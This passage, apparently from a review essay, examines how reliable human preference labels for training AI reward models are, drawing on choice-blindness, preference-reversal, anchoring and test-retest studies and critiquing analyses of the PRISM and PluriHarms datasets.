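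| Chose, then explained the false choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Defending the rejected face roughly halved people's preference for the one they had chosen, but did not clearly reverse it. People rated the rejected face higher in 24% of swapped pairs and 15% of the others, a difference that could be chance in a sample this small. After two weeks the effect had gone. The middle row is perhaps more relevant to ordinary labelling, where nobody swaps the options. Explaining a genuine choice made the preference look stronger for a while than choosing alone did.

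If people came to like whatever they had picked, giving a preference label would slightly change the rater's preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested this with real money and no deception. Participants first chose between a target lottery and a second lottery that was plainly better or worse. For example, one target paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. The second lottery could have the same odds and a top prize 20p lower, so that people would choose the target, or 20p higher, so that they would reject it. Participants later chose between the target and a third lottery with a real trade-off, such as a smaller top prize but a better chance of winning it.

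Each person faced eight of these later choices. Among the 586 people whose first choices had all been sensible, having picked the targets earlier made practically no difference to how often people chose them later. Those who had earlier taken the targets chose them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had earlier rejected them chose them 6.02 times.

This does not contradict the face experiments. Anyone would take an extra 20p, so participants learned nothing about their own tastes from the first choice, whereas they do seem to infer something from a false photograph. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people infer what they like partly from what they believe they have chosen, much as they would infer a stranger's tastes from what the stranger buys. On that account, the belief changes the preference, whether or not the act of choosing does.

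### Raters of AI answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the swap to preference labelling. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and gave each person 20 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Participants read the context, saw two answers side by side and selected the better one. After half the comparisons, a new page showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and participants had to justify the choice. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

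The rejected answer had no letter beside it, and participants could no longer see the other answer. To check whether they had chosen the answer in front of them, they had to remember a text they had read perhaps a minute before.

Participants failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One rater had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer with the planet Venus through the name "morning star". The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. The rater praised it as "specific and accurate", citing the claim about brightness.

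That example is striking but not typical. Wu had AI models sort all 200 justifications by the answer they seemed to describe, with some manual checking:

| What the justification contained | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details of the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the answer on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

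Only the 42 justifications in the third row clearly defend the wrong answer. In the second row, raters gave reasons that fit their original choice but not the text they were shown. Wu treats this as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler explanation is that these raters remembered why they had chosen and started typing without rereading. People can take in a face at a glance, but they have to read a paragraph, and a paid worker has little reason to read the same one twice. The vague justifications in the last row ("Good response. I like it") would suit almost any answer.

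Some participants here too probably noticed the swaps without saying so. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterward. Many preferences may also have been weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not far above chance, and people defend a weak preference less readily.

Wu acknowledges that professional labelling platforms often keep both answers on screen and that routine labelling may not ask for reasons. The rate on such a platform could be quite different.

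### What the 91% measures

Wu's 91% is the probability that a rater says nothing when the screen attributes the wrong answer to them. It does not measure the label error rate, or flip rate $\varepsilon$, because the rater's click settles the label before the swap. The 91% would have been the same even if all 200 original clicks had matched what the raters preferred at that moment.

Wu blurs this distinction by arguing that raters who notice a swap but stay silent still produce a "corrupted training signal". The signal would be corrupted if a platform stored the swapped answer as the label. Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but the human experiment does not estimate how many labels are reversed in practice.

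It does bear on how many existing errors raters would catch. If raters hit the wrong button in 2% of 10,000 comparisons, they produce 200 wrong labels. Suppose the platform then shows each rater the selected answer and asks for a reason, to help them spot these mistakes. If they spot them as rarely as Wu's participants spotted swaps, they will correct 18 and leave 182, lowering the error rate from 2% to 1.82%. Raters could do better than this, since they might well feel their finger slip, whereas nobody can feel a swap. But a developer can't assume that a label is right because the rater saw it again and did not complain.

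Wu argues that the training data are the same whether or not silent raters have noticed that the answer isn't the one they chose, but the remedy is very different. Raters who notice and keep quiet need only an easy way to object, such as a button marked "this is not what I chose", while those who have not noticed need to see both answers again.

The study by Sagana and colleagues suggests that people can correct altered ratings when asked directly. After the first part of the study, the researchers told participants that some of their ratings had been changed, without saying which, and asked for the originals. Participants gave the altered rating in fewer than 3% of cases and came within one point of their original in about 85%. They did almost as well on changes they had missed as on those they had noticed. Sagana and colleagues concede that participants may have rated the faces again instead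 of remembering their original ratings, but either would be enough to correct a label.

The results also limit how developers can use reasons collected after a choice. If the recorded choice is wrong, the rater may still give a sensible reason for it, as happened 42 times in Wu's experiment. A reason that fits the label is therefore weak evidence that the label is correct, and a reward model trained on such reasons could learn to value features of an answer the rater rejected.

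Another risk is that a rater who has just defended a mistaken record may now sincerely prefer the wrong answer, and would then confirm the mistake if shown the same pair again. In the face experiments this effect lasted at least some minutes, but Taya and colleagues found no trace of it after two weeks, so a developer who wants an independent second judgment should probably wait. Whether the effect occurs with AI answers is unknown, because Wu did not ask anyone to compare a pair twice. The Johansson and Taya studies tested only faces that people had already seen, whereas most of the pairs a rater judges are new.

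## Do people have a preference before they are asked?

A swap experiment records a participant's choice and treats it as their preference. That is reasonable if people already have a preference before they are asked. But they may form one only when asked, in which case a different question could have led to a different preference. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, and their best-known evidence for it comes from studies of gambling.

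### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. The riskier bet gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, 386 and 385 points.

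Lichtenstein and Slovic published one student's answers separately. He chose the safer bet over the long shot all three times. They also asked him for the lowest price at which he would sell the right to play each bet. His price for the safer bet was 400 points every time, while his price for the long shot was 500, then 650, then 550.

No single ranking of bets and points fits these answers. His prices mean that he likes the long shot exactly as much as 550 points and the safer bet exactly as much as 400. He would rather have 550 points than 400, so he must like the long shot more, yet he chose the safer bet. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could start again.

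This pattern, called preference reversal, was common. In the first experiment 173 students made imaginary decisions about six pairs, and 73% of them put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The table gives the share of all answers of each kind:

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
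| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Carelessness would be a simpler explanation than construction, and Lichtenstein and Slovic tested it with what amounts to a pair of flip rates. Suppose a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability $p$, reports the opposite with one probability when choosing, and with another when pricing. These errors could make one kind of mismatch more common than the other, for example if most students preferred the safer bet and pricing was harder than choosing. But whatever the two flip rates are, the table has to satisfy

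$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shares in the top row and $c$ and $d$ those in the bottom row. The right-hand side comes to 0.295, and $p(1-p)$ can't exceed 0.25. Even at the nearest possible value, $p = 0.5$, the two kinds of mismatch should be equally common, and they were 42.5% and 3.1%. Random flips around one preference therefore can't explain the results.

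Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. Choosing between bets has no such starting point, so the chances of winning affect the decision more. Their second experiment supports this. Across 49 pairs of bets, differences in the amount to win affected students' prices but not their choices, while differences in the amount to lose affected their choices but not their prices.

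Economists were sceptical of the finding. Grether and Plott, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), tried to discredit it as applied to economics by running experiments with stronger incentives and stricter controls, but the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

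### Wording, anchors and extra options

How the options are described can also change people's answers. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. Another group read about the same options in terms of deaths (400 for certain, or a two-in-three chance of 600), and only 22% took the certain one. One objection is that "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so readers may make different assumptions about them. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports that the effect remains when the descriptions include this information.

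Something similar may happen to raters. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the wording, but the rater may not have known enough about reactors to see that both requests were dangerous. The 16.7% figure also comes from only three pairs of requests.

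Irrelevant numbers may also influence the preferences people state. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth offered an average of $16 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $56 for those in the highest fifth. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a better wine above an ordinary one.

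Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have only a rough range of acceptable prices. If a student agrees to pay $25 for an ordinary wine, she will then price a rare wine above $25 to be consistent. Her prices will look like those of someone with settled values, although the first one was arbitrary. Consistent answers are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that people had a preference before they were asked.

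The size of the anchoring effect is in doubt. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies and described strong early results followed by weaker, less consistent ones. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* repeated Ariely and colleagues' procedure and found very weak effects on ordinary goods and none on lotteries. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) had 316 people roll a die to set the first price for a bottle of wine. People with high rolls then asked €6.07 for the bottle and people with low rolls asked €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ioannidis and colleagues note that wine is familiar and that everyone could see the number was random. Raters of AI answers may be more open to anchoring when the subject is unfamiliar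 and the number looks informative, such as a score already on the screen.

Adding an option can also change which of the original options people prefer, at least in theory. A decoy is an option plainly worse than one of the originals but not the other, and it is supposed to make the one that beats it more attractive. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2015 that rhesus macaques showed this effect in a perceptual task. Ibarra and Suri tried to replicate the finding in *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice* (2025) and did not find a reliable effect. Perceptual tasks are a poor guide to choices between texts, so it remains open whether decoys affect choices between AI answers. This matters whenever raters rank several answers at once and the developer splits the ranking into pairs. Four answers give six pairs, and if a decoy effect exists, the preference recorded for one pair depends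 partly on the other two answers.

### Answers from people with no opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey respondents weren't weighing anything when they answered, unlike people who construct a preference. On several issues, their answers had little relation to those they had given months before. Ghafouri and colleagues describe these responses, known as non-attitudes, as essentially random, and explain that people without an opinion still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can change survey results dramatically. Well-informed people also give non-attitudes on questions they have never considered.

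John Zaller and Stanley Feldman later gave a less bleak explanation of the same instability. They argued that most people hold considerations on both sides of an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. A rater comparing two replies about leaving a marriage might believe both that people should be told hard truths and that a chatbot should not push anyone towards divorce. If seven in ten of her relevant thoughts favour the franker reply, and she answers from the first that occurs to her, she will choose that reply 70% of the time. If she is asked on two separate occasions, she has only a 58% chance of giving the same answer both times ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$).

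Suppose one rater leans toward a response and picks it 70% of the time, while another has no view and picks at random. If each answer is independent, the first rater would agree with herself 58% of the time when asked the same question twice, and the second 50% of the time. A developer who asks each of them twice could hardly tell them apart, though only the first rater's labels contain information about what she values. With enough repetitions, the first rater would settle around 70% for her favored response and the second around 50%. But an even split could also come from someone with strong, exactly balanced reasons for each response.

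### Practice, noise and construction

The economist Charles Plott accepted that people make inconsistent choices but thought they had coherent preferences underneath. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people facing an unfamiliar task are open to all sorts of biases, but with enough practice and good enough incentives, they find out what they want, and their choices come to reflect stable preferences (Sugden, 2024, *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*).

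Some evidence favours Plott. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied reversals in markets with incentives, repetition and feedback, and Collins and James (2015) say these conditions made reversals less frequent. But Sugden and his co-workers found in their own tests that violations of standard theory often persisted when people repeated a task for real money.

After an experiment with real payouts, Lichtenstein and Slovic talked to 11 men whose choices between bets had contradicted the prices they put on them, and explained the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only when shown how an experimenter could take their points, and two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who changed an answer evidently wanted to be consistent, but they may not have had a consistent preference all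 along, since changing either the choice or a price would have removed the contradiction.

Kahneman thought people could sometimes, but not always, say which of two conflicting answers was more truly theirs. In correspondence that Sugden reproduces, Kahneman recalled that people who saw both versions of the disease problem were dumbfounded, and that neither answer seemed right to them. "Preference is gone," he wrote. The observation was informal, but it describes a case in which people have no preference for practice to uncover.

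Another defence of stable preferences does not depend on practice. In a random-utility model, such as the Bradley–Terry model, people have real preferences but express them with some noise. A rater who chooses answer A over answer B 75% of the time then has a weak preference for A, equivalent to a score gap of 1.1 when $\beta = 1$. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation when raters are weighing legitimate considerations, but not when the variation comes from wording or order. A rater who always picks A when it is on the left, and half the time when it is on the right, also picks it 75% of the time if it appears equally often on each side, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two raters alike.

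If Plott is right, the inconsistencies should shrink as people gain experience. If preferences are stable but noisy, different methods should produce the same ranking given enough answers to average out the noise. If people construct a preference to suit the question, different methods should keep producing different rankings, however often the researcher repeats them.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, ran almost exactly this comparison. They gave 184 people two bets: a safer one with an 80% chance of £12, and a long shot with a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and a range of certain sums, four times per sum, from which Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the sum each person liked as much as the bet. At other points in the session, participants stated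 the value of each bet directly, again four times. Any of these decisions might be paid out for real.

| | Safer bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Average value inferred from choices | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Average value stated directly | £8.87 | £18.32 |

When values were inferred from choices, only 13 people showed a reversal, 12 of them in the usual direction. With stated values, 118 people did, 117 of them in the usual direction. Eighty-five people stated a value above £12 for the long shot, more than the safer bet could pay, yet took the safer bet all eight times.

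Noise can't explain this, because the same people had repeated each task. People who stated a high value for one long shot also tended to state a high value for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between the stated value of a long shot and the value inferred from the same person's choices was only 0.17. Both methods were fairly reliable, but at most one could have been a valid measure of a single underlying preference.

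The choices fit the random-utility account quite well. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, points out that reversals seem to imply that people's preferences either are circular or depend on the method of asking. Loomes and Pogrebna found few circular preferences, so most of the effect must come from the method. They decline to say whether choosing or pricing reveals the true preference. A trainer who collects only choices will therefore get data that look orderly and fit the Bradley–Terry model, but won't learn whether another method would reverse some of the rankings.

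### Ratings and comparisons of the same AI answers

When a rater scores two answers separately, the scores imply a preference between them. In 2023 Bansal, Dang and Grover reported that the preferences implied by ratings disagreed with those stated in comparisons about 60% of the time. Their raters tended to score denser answers higher but to favour accuracy when comparing, much as the gamblers focused on different features of a bet when pricing it than when choosing.

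Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people use both formats. Their 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, the dataset Wu used. At one time they scored each answer from 1 to 5, and at another they saw the two answers together and could choose either or neither. Two people judged every pair, so the agreement between a rater's own two verdicts can be set beside the agreement between different raters:

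| | One rater, scores against comparison | Two raters, both comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 60% | 59% |
| A preference in one case, none in the other | 28% | 22% |
| Opposite preferences | 12% | 19% |

By the strictest count, raters agreed with themselves across formats no more often than they agreed with another person. But the 28% in the middle row need not be contradictions, because a rater may give both answers a 4 and still prefer one when she sees them together. Only in the remaining 12% did the rater score one answer higher but prefer the other in the comparison.

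Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. Their figures can't establish this, because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same format. If raters would have reversed 12% of their comparisons on a second attempt in the same format, the change of format made no difference. Loomes and Pogrebna could rule out that explanation for bets because they repeated each task.

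We still have good reason to expect format to have some effect. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment on two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged the candidates separately thought better of the first, presumably because they didn't know whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who saw both preferred the second. An AI answer that lists four side effects of a drug might likewise seem thorough until it is compared with one that lists nine. The comparison corrects a misjudgment if the other five side effects are real and important, but it may create one if they are padding.

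Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common assumption among developers that comparisons give better data than ratings. Raters agreed with each other on 59% of pairs when comparing and 54% when scoring, but they also contradicted each other outright more often when comparing (19% against 14%). These figures measure only agreement between raters, so they don't show which format comes closer to what people want.

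### Where raters are likely to have a preference

The experiments on bets fit the view of Ghafouri and colleagues that preferences are stable when one answer is clearly better and less stable on matters such as political neutrality or emotional support. Lichtenstein and Slovic produced their reversals by pairing bets of nearly equal average value, so people's decisions depended on which feature the question made prominent. If the long shot had also offered the better chance of winning, hardly anyone would have chosen the other bet or priced it higher.

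An answer that is more accurate, clearer and no longer than its rival is like a bet that is better in every way. Changing how the question is asked is more likely to change a rater's verdict when one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder, because the rater must then decide how to weigh accuracy against kindness, and may never have considered that before.

The difficulty of a question doesn't reliably show whether people already have a preference about the answer. Two polite replies to "Hello" are very easy to judge, but most people have no reason to prefer either, and a rating screen without a tie option will record a preference anyway. Part of a hard question can also be easy to judge. If a reply about leaving a marriage includes a false statement about divorce law, raters who know the law will consistently mark it down, even if they have no settled view on whether the reply should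 encourage the person to leave.

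## How often does the same person give the same answer twice?

A rater with a settled preference between two answers should choose the same one if she sees the pair again next week. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed research that relies on people labelling text. They found that researchers often report how much different people agree with each other, but rarely how consistently each person answers. In their own experiments on four language tasks, people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

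### Repeated judgments

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two answers to each, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier ratings. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first rated one answer much better, and 59% (17 of 29) when they had first rated one answer slightly better.

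In all 75 first judgments, the participant preferred one of the two answers, and the study counted a repeat as a match only if the participant preferred the same answer again. The 24 misses may therefore include ties ("about the same") as well as reversals. Across the whole study, participants judged 18% of pairs about the same. If that rate held for the repeats, about 14 of the misses would be ties and about ten would be reversals.

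The sample is also small. Even if the 75 judgments were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers still relied on that difference when they decided to test their reward model only on strong preferences. The conditions probably favoured consistency, because people judged answers to their own questions and an AI model had picked the pairs that differed most.

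Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected many more repeats in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, six pairs of patients came up twice in each of ten sessions over two weeks, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three pairs with an obvious answer, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contentious pairs.

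Those percentages are much higher than 68%, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. Boerstler and colleagues counted how often each person made their more frequent choice, which is always at least half the time. Someone who picks Patient A 86% of the time gives the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only 76% of the time ($0.86^2 + 0.14^2$).

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes of mind. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so they seldom noticed a slip. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the contentious pairs. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and found that people were less stable on contentious pairs when the two patients had similar scores, as the model predicts. However, the analysis covers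 only the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions, and those who dropped out may have been less careful.

People give the same answer more reliably when the task has rules. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a scholar who labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and met 64 word sequences again after weeks or months. With no record of the earlier decisions, the scholar repeated more than 99% of them, helped by how formulaic the documents were.

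Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, also found high stability. Eight people scored pairs of AI answers for similarity from 1 to 5, and each scored three of the pairs again with left and right reversed. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never moved by more than one point. But they saw the repeats within the same session, with as few as 12 other items in between, so they may have remembered some of their scores. Raters judging similarity also don't have to decide whether they care more about accuracy or kindness, which is where preferences seem least settled.

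### What a repeat rate says about error

A developer wants to know how many labels are wrong, and a repeat rate does not give this directly. Suppose a rater has a real preference on every pair and reports the opposite with a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, independently each time. Her two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

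Agreement of 68% then implies $\varepsilon = 0.20$, or one wrong label in five. (The equation has another solution, 0.80, which describes a rater who usually reports the opposite of what she prefers. Repetition can't rule this out.)

Suppose instead that raters have firm preferences on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They agree with themselves on all of the first group and half of the second, which again comes to 68%. But half of the random choices, or 32% of all labels, would contradict any fixed ranking the developer took to be true. These labels don't misreport the raters' preferences, because the raters have none on those pairs.

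More generally, the flip rate may vary from pair to pair or from rater to rater. If its average is $\bar\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - 2\bar\varepsilon(1-\bar\varepsilon) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

Variation in the flip rate therefore raises agreement without making the labels any more accurate. As long as no flip rate exceeds 50%, the average error is lowest when $\varepsilon$ is the same everywhere and highest when every label is either certain or a coin flip. The table gives both limits for the memory study, treating every miss as a reversal:

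| First judgment | Agreement | Average error if ε is constant | Average error if labels are certain or random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 59% | 29% | 41% |
| Much better | 74% | 15% | 26% |
| All | 68% | 20% | 32% |

The kidney choices show that $\varepsilon$ can vary widely. People almost always repeated their answers on the obvious pairs, but on the contentious ones individuals did so between 50% and 100% of the time. The constant-$\varepsilon$ column is therefore probably too optimistic for AI answers as well, though 75 repeats are too few to estimate by how much.

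The two cases call for different remedies. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.20 everywhere, collecting five independent answers to each question and taking the majority raises the share of correct labels from 80% to 94%. If the labels on 64% of pairs are coin flips, the majority on those pairs is also a coin flip, and the share stays at 68%.

Asking a third time doesn't help distinguish the two cases. The chance that all three answers match is $1 - 3\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which, like the chance that two match, depends on $\varepsilon$ only through $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so it is 52% in both cases. Four answers can distinguish them, because a rater with a constant flip rate of 0.20 would split two against two on 15% of pairs, while the mixture of certain and random answers would do so on 24%.

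A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Either of two repeated answers can be wrong, but when a correct prediction is compared with a label, only the label can be wrong. The reward model in the memory study predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, and participants agreed with themselves on 74% of these. The model may still have room to improve, depending on how errors are distributed across the labels. If $\varepsilon$ is constant at 0.15, a model that always predicted the person's preference correctly would match 85% of labels. If the labels are either certain or random, even that model would match only 74%.

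In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used people's self-consistency as a benchmark for AI models that simulate users. They brought back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset after two years and had GPT-4o simulate each one. GPT-4o's individual judgments fell far short of the benchmark.

### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in data that others had collected. They counted two scores from the same rater as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100 on similar material. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

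These are not test–retest rates, because the two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases, and people may well have had reason to score the others differently. The 20% is also hard to reconcile with the average gap of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report for the same 683 pairs. If four fifths of the gaps were below 15 points, the rest would have to average at least 58. A robustness check with a pool of 43,933 pairs gives 55%. That pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, since PRISM participants scored up to four answers to each opening message, and nobody would expect them to give all four the same score.

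The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It is based on seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two requests in four of those pairs deserved different scores. In one of the four, one request asked how a school records pupils' grades, and the other asked which personal details it keeps. Participants gave the first an average score of 28 and the second 51. The researchers later classified 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" judgments as differing in the direction they had expected.

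The other three pairs are better evidence because each asks for the same thing in different words. Two of them are requests for technical help, and in each, more than a fifth of raters scored the two wordings over 30 points apart. The two requests about finding weaknesses in an app had average scores of 48 and 49, so the individual differences cancelled out. The two about overriding a reactor's safety systems had average scores of 80 and 65, a difference that adding more raters would not remove.

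### Classifying the inconsistent scores

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had scored the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted them into four groups:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
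| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores disagreed, and they acknowledge that the sample therefore can't show how common each group is among labels in general. The 57% figure is not an estimate of the share of all labels that are non-attitudes. If people had also scored a thousand repeated answers consistently, the same 44 cases would be a minor problem.

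The classification also depends heavily on what Ghafouri and colleagues thought people could care about. They classified a case as a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible reason to prefer a higher or lower score. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. They treat this pattern as support for their categories, but it follows largely from the rule they used. The same scores might have come from someone who liked the greeting at first but was tired of it by the third conversation.

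Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants saw two answers from the same model side by side at every turn after the first. In one of the 44 cases, the prompt is "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", and the two identical replies mention investing money. The model probably produced the same text twice for one screen, and the participant, who had to score both copies, gave one 100 and the other 50. She is unlikely to have typed that sentence in two separate conversations and received the same reply. Scoring identical text so differently is still odd, but it is weak evidence of whether her preferences last. PRISM participants also moved a slider without seeing the number, so they could not deliberately repeat an earlier score.

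### Do inconsistent raters lean one way?

The paper's most consequential claim is that inconsistent raters tend to judge requests less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored requests 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half, and that the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. They conclude that treating all raters alike makes the combined verdict too permissive.

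PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so it measures inconsistency indirectly. It groups the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divides the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance of random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent, and a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how widely the scores varied.

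But requests on one theme may deserve very different scores. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the *PluriHarms* dataset to cover the whole range from harmless to plainly harmful. They used a language model to write 11 versions of each starting request, at 11 levels of harm, then selected 150 requests, favoring the middle levels. A rater who notices these differences will give widely spread scores.

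Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing harm. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another scores them 95, 95, 100, 100 and 100. The variance is 800 for the first and 6 for the second. If random groups of scores have a variance of 1,000 for both raters, their ratios are 0.8 and 0.006. By this measure the second rater is far more consistent, although the first put the requests in the right order and may have been certain of every score. The second rater also has the higher average, so raters like these two would produce a negative correlation between average score and ratio even if neither changed her mind.

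The scale's ceiling adds to the problem. People who score every alarming request near 100 will look consistent when researchers compare similar requests, because their scores have little room to vary. Dividing by each rater's variance only partly corrects for this, because a strict rater may still give low scores to harmless requests on other themes, which keeps their overall variance high.

The headline figure of 13 points is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would change the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

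Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. To simulate small labelling teams, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether a request scored above 50. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 requests. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two together.

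Some of those changes would probably have occurred with any two groups of raters, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, where a small shift is enough to change the majority. Comparing the result with a random split of the same raters would show how many. The finding still suggests that removing the "inconsistent" raters would make the data stricter, but it does not establish that the lenient raters were less sure of their views.

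### Building repeats into a dataset

Ghafouri and colleagues' practical advice does not depend on these estimates. They recommend that repeated items make up 5% to 8% of each rater's work, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. For more money, a developer can also reword some items, reverse the order of the answers, or include several items that touch on the same value.

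The suggested 15 to 20 repeats per rater seem too few to estimate how consistent one person is. A rater who gives the same answer 68% of the time in the long run could easily do so on anywhere from 10 to 17 of 20 repeats, and someone choosing at random between two options would do so on about 10. Pooling the repeats across raters still gives a good estimate of consistency for the whole dataset, but methods that weight raters by reliability have to account for the uncertainty about each individual.

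### Agreement between people

Most projects report only how often different people agree. Wu reports that on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's raters 63% of the time, compared with 56% for Wu's own participants.

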